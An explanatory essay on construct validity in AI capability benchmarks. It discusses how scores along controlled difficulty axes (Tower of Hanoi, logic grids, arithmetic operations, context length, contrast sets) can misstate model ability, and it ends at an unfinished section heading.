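# Construct validity in capability benchmarks: what score changes along a controlled difficulty axis show about a model

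## Difficulty, capability and construct validity: the terms

A capability benchmark is a set of problems, with a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers use to estimate what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. In many benchmarks, the designer makes the problems harder in stages by changing one feature, such as the length of a text or the number of steps in a solution, and records how the score changes. Large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to write text, tend to score lower as that feature increases. Researchers have often interpreted such declines as evidence that a model lacks an ability such as planning or reasoning. Construct validity concerns whether the scores support that interpretation. Psychologists developed the concept in the 1950s for tests of human abilities and personality.

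### A running example: the Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three rods and disks of different sizes. The disks start stacked on one rod in order of size, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to another rod, one disk at a time. Only the top disk of a stack may move, and it may never be placed on a smaller disk.

The shortest solution for N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves. The largest disk cannot move until all the others are on the spare rod, and getting them there is itself a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with N − 1 disks. The largest disk then moves once, and solving the smaller puzzle again puts the other disks on top of it. If T(N) is the number of moves in the shortest solution, then T(N) = 2T(N − 1) + 1, which gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, reaching 255 for eight disks.

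The Tower of Hanoi suits benchmark designers because they can set the number of disks to any value without changing the rules and can check every move with a short program. A model that solves the puzzle with three disks and fails with eight may be unable to plan far enough ahead, but other differences between the two tasks could also explain the failure. A complete answer grows from 7 moves to 255, and the model has to keep track of the disks throughout. The number of possible arrangements grows from 27 to 6,561. Full solutions for three disks are probably far more common in training text than full solutions for eight, so a model may be able to reproduce the short one from memory. A person asked to write out 255 nearly identical lines might instead give the general rule or a few lines of code. A model trained on human writing may do the same, and a scoring program that looks only for listed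 moves will mark the answer wrong.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, describe two of these effects in general terms. They call the first amalgamation, and their example is a question that combines ten simple additions and counts as correct only if all ten sums are right. This question is much harder than a single addition because the chances of error accumulate, but it takes no more skill in arithmetic. They argue that amalgamation makes capabilities look lower than they are. The second effect, familiarity, can make them look higher, because a model that met similar questions in training may answer from memory. A 255-move answer resembles the ten additions in that one bad move makes the whole answer wrong. But each move in the puzzle also depends on the position left by the earlier moves, and keeping track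 of that position may count as a demand in its own right.

### Benchmarks, items and difficulty axes

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, treat a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for a phenomenon of interest. In the GSM8K benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to grade-school word problems, and the metric is the share of answers that exactly match the correct ones. Each problem is an item. In a Tower of Hanoi benchmark, an item would be one puzzle with its instructions, and the metric might be the share of puzzles in which every move was legal and the stack ended on the right rod.

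A capability is what a model can do under stated conditions, as distinct from what it did on one test. The conditions include the wording of the request, the length allowed for the answer and any tools the model may use. For example, a model that can write and run a program has an easy way to solve the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, because the program that solves three disks also solves eight. The same model may fail when it has to write out each move itself. The claim that the model can solve the eight-disk puzzle is therefore incomplete without the conditions.

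A construct is a property that researchers can't observe directly and so infer from scores. Planning and reasoning are constructs, and each is broader than any single kind of test item. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, points out that psychologists count several kinds of task as reasoning, including continuing a sequence, judging a syllogism and searching for a multi-step plan. The Tower of Hanoi belongs only to the last kind.

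The difficulty axis is the feature that a designer varies to make items harder, here the number of disks. The success curve is the probability that a model succeeds at each value on that axis. Since most models can answer the same question differently each time, "probability" here means roughly the share of successes over many attempts.

A confound is a feature that changes along with the difficulty axis and could itself explain the change in score, such as answer length in the Tower of Hanoi. A surface feature is a property of an item's wording, format, length or numbers that is not part of the intended demand, such as whether the instructions call the rods A, B and C or 1, 2 and 3. A surface feature that stays the same at every size can lower the whole success curve without being a confound. Surface features become confounds when they change along the axis. For example, if a benchmark numbers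 its disks, puzzles with ten or more disks include two-digit labels.

Benchmarks often require skills other than the one they are named for. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 21.1% required answers in a structured format such as JSON, a notation for exchanging data between programs. Producing the format correctly can itself be hard for a model, so Bean and colleagues recommend testing that skill separately to avoid mistaking formatting errors for failures of reasoning.

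### A formula for the success curve

Statisticians who work on tests often give the success curve a particular shape, the logistic function:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability of a correct answer and exp is the exponential function. θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability, and b is the item's difficulty on the same scale. When the two are equal, P is one half, so an item's difficulty is the ability at which a test-taker has an even chance of solving it. The slope a determines how steeply P falls as difficulty rises past ability.

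Suppose, for illustration, that an item's difficulty equals its number of disks, and that a model has an ability of 6 and a slope of 1.5. With eight disks, θ − b is −2, so −a(θ − b) is 3. Since exp(3) is about 20.1, P is 1/(1 + 20.1), or about 0.05. The same model would solve three disks with probability 0.99, five with 0.82 and seven with 0.18. With the same ability but a slope of 5, the probabilities for five and seven disks would be 0.99 and 0.01, and the scores would appear to collapse suddenly on a graph.

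The formula belongs to item response theory, a family of statistical models used to estimate test-takers' abilities and items' difficulties together from right and wrong answers. Birnbaum (1968), in *Some Latent Trait Models*, set out this logistic version with a constant of 1.7 in the exponent, which brings the curve close to an older one based on the normal distribution and otherwise only changes the units of *a*. Birnbaum's curves show how the chance of success on one item rises with the test-taker's ability, whereas a success curve along a difficulty axis shows how one test-taker's chance of success changes across items.

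That reversal adds assumptions. In item response theory, b is estimated from many test-takers' answers. A benchmark designer instead chooses the number of disks in advance and assumes that b rises with it, which is likely for this puzzle but can still be checked. Drawing one smooth curve through all the sizes also assumes that every size has the same slope, but items in real tests differ in slope. In five language tests taken by 3,805 people, Birnbaum found that items varied in how sharply they separated strong from weak test-takers, by about five times as much as sampling error would explain.

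The range of puzzle sizes also matters. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Efficiency*, a textbook chapter on the design of AI evaluations, explains that researchers learn most about a model's ability from items it has about a 50% chance of solving. In the simplest version of the formula, with a slope of 1, the information in a single answer is P(1 − P), where P is the model's chance of solving the item. This is 0.25 when P is 0.5 and about 0.01 when P is 0.99. A benchmark with only three-disk and ten-disk puzzles would show that the imaginary model's limit lies somewhere between the two, but not the shape of the curve.

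A more basic limitation is that the formula uses only the difference between θ and b. A low probability means that the item was too hard for the test-taker, whatever made it hard. An eight-disk puzzle whose difficulty came entirely from the length of the answer could produce the same curve as one whose difficulty came entirely from planning.

### Construct validity

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, argued that a test needs construct validation whenever someone interprets it as a measure of a quality that no single procedure defines. They imagined a "test X" whose scores correlate at 0.50 (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation) with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed a psychology exam. Describing the experiment is enough to support the correlation, but other explanations become relevant once someone claims that test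 X measures proneness to anxiety. The test might instead measure academic ambition, in which case a threat to the students' money should produce a different result from a threat to their grades.

Cronbach and Meehl then also imagined that scores on test X correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. The positive correlations are what a measure of anxiety should give, and the near-zero ones count against the idea that X measures ambition. Confidence that X measures anxiety grows as the theory of anxiety explains more of these results, including the near-zero correlations.

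A model's score of 5% on the eight-disk puzzles is an observed result, like the bare correlation. Concluding from it that the model is poor at planning is an interpretation, like the claim about anxiety, and the score could have other explanations, such as trouble with long answers.

Cronbach and Meehl's example of hunger is even closer to a difficulty axis. An experimenter can fix the number of hours since an animal last ate. But a theorist who uses "hunger" to mean the body's need for food will not accept those hours as equivalent to hunger, because they leave out factors such as how much energy the animal has spent. The number of disks is just as exact and as easy to set, but a researcher similarly has to argue for how it relates to the demand for planning.

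Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, held that validity is a property of how people interpret a score, not of the test itself. The same Tower of Hanoi results could be good evidence about how reliably a model carries out long procedures and poor evidence about its reasoning in general. Messick named two main threats to validity. The first is construct underrepresentation, where a test measures too little of the construct, as may happen when a claim about reasoning rests on one puzzle. The second is construct-irrelevant variance, where a test also measures something besides the construct, which can raise or lower scores. For example, a history exam written in difficult prose understates what poor readers know about history, while a reading test built on a famous passage inflates the scores of people who already know it.

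Both distortions could affect the same success curve. If memorised solutions raise the score at three disks and the length of the solution lowers it at eight, the curve will fall more steeply than it would if scores depended only on planning ability.

Whether a demand is irrelevant depends on the construct, and Messick called the question "tricky and contentious". He observed that skill in communicating mathematical ideas might be a distraction in a test of mathematical knowledge, but that American mathematics teachers had made it part of the broader construct of "mathematical power". Similarly, keeping track of 255 moves is irrelevant to whether a model can find a plan, but relevant to whether it can carry out a long plan without a slip. Designers could avoid much of the disagreement over difficulty axes by saying in advance which of these abilities they mean to test.

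Theorists still disagree about what validity is, but a benchmark can fall short on any of their accounts if its designers give no argument connecting its scores to the construct. Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% of the articles they reviewed presented some evidence of their benchmark's construct validity.

### What makes an item hard

In 1983 the psychologist Susan Embretson distinguished two kinds of evidence that earlier writers had tended to treat as one, a distinction that Yang and Embretson restate in *Construct Validity and Cognitive Diagnostic Assessment*. The first, construct representation, concerns the processes, strategies and knowledge that people use to solve test items. Evidence for it comes from experiments that change item features and measure the effect on performance, from mathematical models of the solution process, and from eye-tracking records. The second, nomothetic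 span, concerns how test scores correlate with scores on other measures.

Test scores can correlate well with other outcomes even when the test is a poor measure of the intended ability. Yang and Embretson give the example of a quantitative reasoning test whose items people solve mainly by picking up hints from the wrong multiple-choice options. Such a test might still correlate well with school grades, but it would be a poor measure of reasoning as a general approach to problems, because solving the items does not take that kind of reasoning.

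Loe, Sun and colleagues (2018) gathered both kinds of evidence in *Evaluating an Automated Number Series Item Generator Using Linear Logistic Test Models*, which tested a program that writes number series for people to complete. They started from five mental operations that a solver might need and built types of puzzle from different combinations of them. One operation is noticing that two series alternate, as in 1 2 2 4 3 6 4 8, which combines 1 2 3 4 with 2 4 6 8. A statistical model predicted each item's difficulty from the operations it required, and all five operations were significant predictors, which is evidence of construct representation. For nomothetic span, Loe and colleagues compared the scores with a 16-item test of general cognitive ability and found moderate to high correlations. The program did not systematically control which arithmetic operations the series used, so some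 items may have been harder because of their arithmetic rather than their pattern.

A difficulty axis rests on a claim about construct representation. A designer who adds disks to the Tower of Hanoi to test planning claims that extra disks make the puzzle harder by requiring more planning. Correlations with other planning tests cannot establish this on their own, since long answers might lower the scores on all of them. The designer needs to vary planning demand and answer length separately and see which affects the score.

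### Three conclusions from a falling curve

The most modest conclusion from a falling success curve is that the score fell, but even this takes some care with small samples. If a model solves eight of ten puzzles at one size and five of ten at the next, the two sizes could easily be equally hard for it, because chance alone would split thirteen successes at least that unevenly about 35% of the time. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

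A stronger conclusion is that the named demand caused the score to fall. To support this, the designer has to show that the score drops when planning becomes harder and the confounds stay constant. For instance, the designer could ask only for the next move from a position partway through the puzzle, which would keep the answer one move long at every size. Some confounds would remain, since positions with more disks take longer to describe and are probably less familiar.

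The strongest conclusion, that the model lacks the capability, does not follow from the second conclusion. A greater need for planning might really lower a model's success rate from 99% to 80%, but a model that succeeds four times in five can do the task, though not reliably. Even where the rate drops to zero, the claim holds only under the conditions of the test. Extending it requires testing other wordings, other answer formats and a larger allowance for the answer, and finding that the failure persists. Experiments on the Tower of Hanoi have led to a dispute over this step.

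Researchers disagree about how much a drop in scores along a difficulty axis can show about a model. Some think that designers who generate their own items can isolate one demand well enough to attribute the drop to it. Others stress that scores can understate a capability when items make additional demands, such as a long answer, or overstate it when the material is familiar to the model. Still others think researchers should validate a difficulty axis as psychologists would a test, including with evidence about what makes its items hard, before using it to judge what a model can do.

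## The case for controlled difficulty: how designers isolate one demand

Researchers who generate their own test items often object that a ready-made benchmark gives only one average score. If the score is high, the model may have seen the questions in training, and if it is low, researchers can't tell which feature of the questions caused the errors. Ready-made benchmarks also have too few hard items. In *GSM-Infinite*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) estimated how many arithmetic operations each problem in the GSM8K test set requires. Most of the roughly 1,300 problems took three or four. Only 26 took exactly eight, which is too few to measure a model's accuracy at that level to within 15 percentage points.

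A program that writes the problems can supply thousands at every level of difficulty. Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025), in *ZebraLogic*, wanted such a test of logical reasoning to separate reasoning from subject knowledge, give precise control over complexity, limit the benefit of memorised training data and score answers objectively.

Their results also illustrate what an average can hide. OpenAI's o1 model solved 81.0% of their puzzles and DeepSeek-R1 solved 78.7%, which looks like a small lead for o1 across the board. But R1 did slightly better on the easier puzzles, while o1 led by 14 points on the hardest group. (Lin and colleagues ran o1 three times and kept the best result, so some of that lead may come from the extra attempts.)

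A graded test also rules out some explanations that a single score leaves open. For example, confusing instructions could explain a low average score. But if scores fall as difficulty increases, the explanation has to involve something that changes with difficulty, or something whose effect changes with it.

### The argument in premises

The case for controlled difficulty can be set out as follows:

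1. The items are new, so the model cannot have learned their answers in training.
2. A program checks every answer against exact rules, so the scores do not depend on a grader's opinion.
3. The score falls as the named demand rises, by more than chance would explain.
4. **Nothing else relevant changed** between the easy items and the hard ones (the control premise).
5. Therefore, the rise in the named demand caused the fall in the score.

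A good generator, a scoring program and enough items can secure the first three premises. The control premise is harder to secure because it covers everything the designer did not vary on purpose. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) state the control premise explicitly in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. They use one prompt template per puzzle at all levels and conclude that "variation in performance is attributable only to changes in task complexity".

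Defenders of the method can accept that hard and easy items differ in more than difficulty. For example, a puzzle with more pieces takes more words to describe. They claim that such differences are too small to matter or are part of the demand itself, and that a designer who suspects otherwise can build a version of the test to check.

### Building a difficulty axis

The designer first names the demand as narrowly as possible, for example as "combining clues to rule out arrangements" rather than "reasoning", which is too broad to guide the design. The narrower name suggests what to vary.

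The next step is to write a generator, a program that produces items from one parameter. The Tower of Hanoi has only one standard starting position for each number of disks. Other tasks allow many items at each level, and the generator picks among them at random.

The designer then fixes the wording and the answer format. Utsho and colleagues, for example, give every model the same Tower of Hanoi instructions and change only the number of disks. The model has to return a list of moves, each naming a disk, the rod it leaves and the rod it goes to.

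Every item needs a solution, and a random generator doesn't guarantee one. Utsho and colleagues include the water jug puzzle, in which the player fills, empties and pours between two jugs to measure out a target amount. With jugs of 4 and 6 litres, the player can never leave exactly 5 litres in either jug, because every reachable amount is a multiple of 2. In general, the target must be a multiple of the largest number that divides both capacities, and no larger than the bigger jug. If impossible items were more common at higher levels, scores would fall even if the model did equally well on the solvable items at every level.

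The fewer items there are at each difficulty level, the noisier the curve. If a model's true success rate at a level is 50%, its score on 40 items will usually fall within about 15 points of that rate, and its score on 500 items will usually fall within about 4.

Finally, a program scores the answers and gives no credit for a fluent explanation. For the Tower of Hanoi, it applies the model's moves in order, tracking the disks on each rod, and rejects the answer if any move breaks the rules or the complete stack does not end up on the target rod.

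### Logic grids scaled by search space

Lin and colleagues built ZebraLogic from logic grid puzzles, also known as zebra puzzles. Each puzzle describes a row of houses whose occupants differ in attributes such as name, drink and hobby. The model has to use clues such as "The person who likes milk is Eric" to find the only arrangement that fits them all.

The difficulty axis is the size of the search space. With N houses and M attributes, the values of each attribute can go in N! orders, so there are (N!)^M possible arrangements. Three houses with four attributes give 1,296, and six houses with six attributes give about 1.4 × 10^17. Lin and colleagues' generator starts from a random solution and lists every true clue of certain types. It then tries removing clues one by one, while a logic-solving program checks that the remaining clues still allow only the original solution. The benchmark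 has 1,000 puzzles, 40 for each of 25 grid sizes. The clue types, the worked example in the prompt and the JSON answer format are the same for every puzzle.

The table below shows the percentage of puzzles that several models solved. Small puzzles have fewer than 1,000 possible arrangements, medium ones up to a million, large ones up to 10 billion, and extra-large ones more than that. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues, 2026) tested the Qwen3 models, which are newer but much smaller, on the same puzzles. The other results come from Lin and colleagues.

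| Model | Small | Medium | Large | Extra-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 97.2 | 92.1 | 78.0 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.4 | 95.7 | 73.5 | 28.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.7 | 28.9 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 80.0 | 19.6 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o, at least one of 128 attempts correct | 99.7 | 92.9 | 49.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-4B Instruct | 97.8 | 85.7 | 48.0 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 79.1 | 7.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

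Lin and colleagues called the decline a "curse of complexity" and took it as a sign of inherent limits in the models of early 2025. The difficulty at which models fail has since risen. Qwen3-4B Instruct, with only 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), solved 48% of the large puzzles, while GPT-4o solved 2.5%. GPT-4o's results with 128 attempts per puzzle also complicate the idea of an inherent limit. The model found the answer to 92.9% of the medium puzzles at least once, while 128 random guesses would succeed on at most about a tenth of them.

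The design removes several confounds because the puzzles require no specialist knowledge, their solutions are random, and the solver check rules out ambiguous items. Lin and colleagues also measured difficulty by counting how often Z3, a standard solver, ran into a contradiction and had to backtrack. On puzzles with up to about 20 of these conflicts, the model o1-preview wrote roughly 400 tokens (words or pieces of words) of hidden reasoning per conflict. This fits the idea that harder puzzles required more search.

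Skaisgiris and colleagues provide stronger evidence that search is the obstacle. They had a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters translate the clues into a formal code and left the search to an exact solver, which gave the model feedback when the translation allowed no solution or several. Together, they solved 51.5% of the extra-large puzzles. The model alone solved none, although it could evidently translate the clues well enough in about half.

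Enlarging the grid still changes other things, including the number of clues and the number of entries to fill in. The smallest puzzles have 4 entries and the largest have 36, and a single wrong entry fails the whole puzzle. *MultiZebraLogic* (2025) partly addresses this by adding irrelevant clues, which lengthen a puzzle without enlarging its grid. The paper reports that OpenAI's o3-mini solved 42% of grids labelled 4×5 when each puzzle included five irrelevant clues.

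A puzzle's content also affects how often a model solves it. In *Evaluating Implicit Biases in LLM Reasoning through Logic Grid Puzzles* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 59.5% of puzzles whose solutions matched social stereotypes, 51.4% of neutral ones and 40.1% of those that went against stereotypes, all at the same grid size. Assigning content at random across grid sizes would keep this effect from distorting how scores change with size, but the scores would still partly reflect the content.

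The last row of the table shows a subtler problem. Qwen3-4B Thinking, which is trained to reason at length before it answers, did far worse than the Instruct version. Skaisgiris and colleagues limited each answer to 4,096 tokens, and the Thinking model probably ran out before finishing. In Lin and colleagues' tests, o1-preview used an average of 5,346 hidden reasoning tokens per puzzle. The limit was the same at every puzzle size, but it would have cut off more answers as the puzzles grew. For the control premise to hold, a fixed condition must also have the same effect at every difficulty level.

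### Arithmetic problems scaled by number of operations

GSM-Infinite generates word problems like those in GSM8K, but with any number of operations. The generator draws a graph in which each point is a quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity helps determine another. If eggs cost twice as much as tomatoes, an arrow runs from the price of tomatoes to the price of eggs. It picks one quantity to ask about, counts the operations on the shortest route to that quantity, and keeps the problem only if the count matches the intended level. It then turns the graph into a story about zoo animals, schools or film festivals, avoiding real places and people so that outside knowledge can't interfere.

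The designers can also add irrelevant quantities. These depend on quantities in the real problem but are never used to calculate its answer, so the answer stays the same. The benchmark has a factorial design, in which the number of operations and the amount of irrelevant text vary independently, so researchers can separate their effects.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues found that accuracy fell along a smooth S-shaped curve as the number of operations increased. On their medium-difficulty problems, a logistic function fitted the results of three very different models with an R² above 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit. On the hard problems without irrelevant text, accuracy first dropped below 50% at 6 operations for Llama-3.1-8B, 18 for GPT-4o, 70 for o3-mini and 100 for DeepSeek-R1. Irrelevant text also lowered accuracy. For DeepSeek-V3, the area under the accuracy curve, averaged over three kinds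 of problem, shrank by about two thirds as the context grew from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

These results date from early 2025, and R1 already averaged 94% on hard problems with up to 30 operations. Researchers can therefore learn little about strong models from problems with few operations, though they still use them to test weaker ones. In *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (2026), differences between versions of a model grew as the number of operations per problem increased from one to eight.

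In an early version of the benchmark, accuracy dropped suddenly for a reason unrelated to ability. On long but simple problems, some models wrote so much reasoning that they hit the output limits of the services running them, often about 4,000 tokens. The designers changed the question to make each problem harder, so that accuracy fell at lower operation counts.

The designers also found that a problem's difficulty depends on more than the number of operations. A "forward" problem gives the parts and asks for the total, while a "reverse" problem gives the total and asks for a missing part. On the medium-difficulty set, 17 of 18 models did worse on reverse problems. If higher levels had included more reverse problems, the results would have overstated the effect of extra operations, so the designers put equal numbers of both kinds at every level.

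The generator removes memorised answers, shortages of hard items and most outside knowledge. It can't separate the number of operations from the amount of working they require, and problems with many operations are also longer. New items may also still be of a familiar type. *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* trained its models on problems from the GSM-Infinite generator and tested them on 1,600 new ones from the same source, so the models had already practised the format.

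Researchers can control familiarity better if they also control the training. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) argues this for iGSM, an earlier generator whose method of building problems GSM-Infinite borrows. A model trained only on iGSM problems up to a certain length has never seen a longer one, so testing it on longer problems measures how far its method extends. This works for small experimental models but not for commercial ones, whose training data outsiders can't inspect.

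### Fixed tasks in growing contexts

*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) keeps the task fixed and lengthens the text around it. In the simplest of its 13 tasks, the model must find the number in a sentence such as "One of the special magic numbers for long-context is: 12345", hidden in a long text. In others, it must find several hidden items, follow a chain of variables that share a value, pick out the most common words or answer questions about documents. *RULER* uses 500 examples of each task at each of six lengths, from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens.

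The short version of each task serves as a control. A model that finds the number in 4,000 tokens understands the instructions and can produce the answer, so a failure at 128,000 must have another cause. Over this range, GPT-4's average score fell from 96.6% to 81.2% and Llama-3.1-70B's from 96.5% to 66.6%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell only from 96.7% to 94.4%. Hsieh and colleagues defined a model's "effective length" as the longest input length at which it scored above 85.6%, the score of the older Llama-2-7B at 4,000 tokens. All the models they tested had a claimed context length of at least 32,000 tokens, but only about half passed the threshold at that length.

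More recent scores show which tasks remain hard. In *Merlin* (2026), Gemini found the right item every time in one of the hardest retrieval tasks, at both 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. On a question-answering task, Claude scored 76% at the shorter length and 74% at the longer one, a difference of one question out of 50. This small drop suggests that most of Claude's errors had some source other than text length, at least over this range, though the 74% score alone could easily be mistaken for a failure to cope with long text. *Double-P* (2026) reports a similar gap between tasks for the small open model Qwen3-8B, which scored at least 99% on most retrieval tasks at 16,000 tokens but only 59.5% and 50.5% on the two question-answering tasks.

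Length still affects scores in other recent open models. *LoongRL* (2025) reports that the score of LoongRL-14B, a model trained specifically to reason over long texts, fell from 97.6% at 4,000 tokens to 79.9% at 128,000.

Holding the task constant keeps the question and most of the answers the same, but the position of the relevant passage can still vary, and RULER does not report results by position. The kind of added text also matters. When Zhou, Liu and colleagues tested the variable-tracking task at about 8,000 tokens, a system that could retrieve only 2,000 tokens of relevant-looking text still scored 98.4%, because the filler was easy to distinguish from the relevant text. A falling score on that task therefore reflects trouble with long text whose filler is easy to filter out. Retrieval systems had much more difficulty filtering out the irrelevant quantities in GSM-Infinite.

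Refusals can also be mistaken for an effect of length. Hsieh and colleagues began the answer for the model, partly to stop it from refusing. *Jamba-1.5* (2024) nonetheless could not reproduce Gemini's high scores and noted that Gemini often refused or failed to answer. The fixed answer format is also less suited to models that reason before they answer. To test such models, *LoongRL* removed the prompt ending that asks for a direct completion.

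Hsieh and colleagues caution that they could not check whether RULER's artificial tasks predict performance on real long documents. They recommend it as a convenient check on behaviour but prefer more realistic tests where those exist.

### Minimal pairs that differ in one feature

The other three techniques raise a demand in steps, whereas contrast sets make a small edit that changes the correct answer and little else. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, edited items from ten existing language datasets by hand. One item asks whether a sentence about two similar-looking dogs is true of a pair of photographs. Changing "two" to "three" makes the sentence false. The topic, vocabulary and length hardly change, so a model that relies on any of them will tend to give the same answer to both versions and get one wrong.

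The models of the time lost between 4.6 and 25.7 points on the edited items. On DROP, a test of reasoning about numbers in a passage, the score fell from 79.9 to 54.2. Accuracy in telling positive from negative IMDb film reviews fell from 93.8% to 84.2%. These models are obsolete and were trained on each dataset separately, so their scores are not evidence about current systems, but the technique still applies.

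Gardner and colleagues also measured consistency, which is how often a model got every version of an item right. On the film reviews, the model was right on 93.8% of the originals and 84.2% of the edited versions, so unrelated errors would have left about 79% of pairs fully correct. The actual figure was close to that, at 77.8%. Their grammar test used sentences such as "They demanded talks with great urgency", where the "with" phrase describes the demanding, and "They demanded talks with local US commanders", where it describes the talks. The program was right on 64.7% of the originals and 46.0% of the edited versions, so unrelated errors would have left about 30% of pairs fully correct, but only 17.3% were. The program apparently tended to choose the same structure whatever the phrase meant, which an average score would not have shown.

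To check whether the edits had simply made the items harder, Gardner and colleagues had team members answer original and edited items from four datasets they had not edited. Their scores were 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on the edited items, a smaller drop than the models' on every dataset. The four did not include DROP, even though some of its edits deliberately added reasoning steps. But the model scored higher on those edits (67.5) than on edits that only reordered events (47.3), so the extra steps were probably not the main cause of its decline.

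Minimal pairs control topic and style more tightly than a generator can, but they depend on the editor's judgement that only the intended feature changed. That judgement can be wrong. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), a reanalysis of GSM-Symbolic, points out that when the benchmark changed the names and numbers in arithmetic problems, the new numbers tended to be larger than the originals. Gardner and colleagues also stress that contrast sets have only negative predictive power. Failure can reveal that a model relies on the wrong feature, but success can't establish that it relies on the right one, because no one can write every possible edit.

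### Nine puzzles with fixed rules

Utsho and colleagues applied the full procedure to nine puzzles, extending the approach of an earlier study by Apple researchers. They used the Tower of Hanoi, river crossing, checker jumping, water jugs, Sudoku, Rubik's Cube, graph colouring, puzzles that replace digits with letters, and Boolean satisfiability (finding true or false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions). Each puzzle had five or six levels. They intended the first level to check that the model understood the rules and answer format, and the fifth to exceed what models could usually do.

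The six models tested included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, which were recent at the time but now have successors. Averaged over all puzzles, the success rate fell most steeply between the third and fourth levels. GPT-5 Pro succeeded on about 80% of all tests and Gemini 3 Pro on more than 70%. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 passed the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi. GPT-5 Pro did best on satisfiability, where it passed even the sixth level. Only DeepSeek V3.2 solved the sixth level of Rubik's Cube.

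This variation across puzzles is some of the best evidence for testing several axes. A claim that GPT-5 Pro can't handle long chains of dependent steps would fit its Tower of Hanoi result but would be hard to reconcile with its success on checker jumping, where it kept succeeding at higher difficulty than the other models did. Utsho and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability in these models depends closely on the structure of the task.

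They attribute the falling scores to models losing track of the puzzle's state and failing to enforce its rules once complexity passes a certain point. The scoring programs support this description because they record exactly which rule an answer broke, but the cause is less certain because the levels often change several things at once. A harder letter-and-digit puzzle can have more letters, longer numbers and more carrying between columns, and a harder Tower of Hanoi always has a longer answer. The results also give only one outcome (pass, fail or collapse) for each model at each level of a puzzle, which is too little to estimate a probability of success.

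On Sudoku, four of the six models failed even at the first level. Their scores could not fall any further, so they cannot show the effect of rising difficulty. The models may have failed because of the puzzle, the required 81-character answer, or both.

Utsho and colleagues acknowledge that they used one style of prompt and that some of these classic puzzles may have appeared in training data. Planning tests that disguise the names of objects and actions are one way to check for such familiarity. The token budget may also explain part of the fall. The researchers set it high enough to avoid cutting off answers at the lower levels but did not raise it for the higher ones, and they counted an answer as a collapse if it was incomplete or unreadable when the budget ran out. Repeating the hardest levels with a larger budget could show how much of the fall came from this limit.

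## The case that scores can misstate ability in both directions

A token limit is one of many obstacles that can stop a model from showing what it can do. Some philosophers and psychologists therefore treat a low score as weak evidence of inability until researchers have ruled out other explanations. They are equally cautious about high scores, since a model can pass a test without the ability the test was meant to measure.

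### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what speakers know about their language, from performance, how they use it on a particular occasion. Nested sentences illustrate the difference. Most English speakers struggle with "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died", which means the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the mouse and the mouse died. Each extra nested clause makes the sentence harder, so the number of clauses is a difficulty axis for people.

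Linguists usually explain the difficulty of deep nesting by saying that speakers know the rule but run out of working memory, rather than that English grammar forbids it. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) points out that the memory explanation accounts for why the difficulty grows with each level and why it depends on details such as whether the innermost noun is a pronoun.

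Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define performance and competence without assuming that machines have knowledge. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They argue that researchers readily doubt a language model's successes but seldom give its failures the same scrutiny.

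Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, recommended the precautions that psychologists take with infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that objects fall, but the cause may be poor motor control. They stare longer at an object floating without support than at a supported one, which suggests that they expect unsupported objects to fall. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax, which made a real limit on his language ability more likely, since signing doesn't depend on the vocal tract.

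Firestone applied the same reasoning to image-recognition programs. Some of them labelled meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle, which no person would do unprompted. But the programs had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from labels on the same list, the people agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict.

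Other differences remained after this kind of check. Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, and all stayed at or near chance. People learn one of the problems from six examples, but the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. Firestone concluded that the difference was real, because blurred vision could not explain the failure and people and networks chose between the same two answers. Those networks are now old, but the reasoning still applies.

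Human baselines need checking too. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner (2019) warned that critics often judge machines against an exaggerated view of human ability.

### Auxiliary demands

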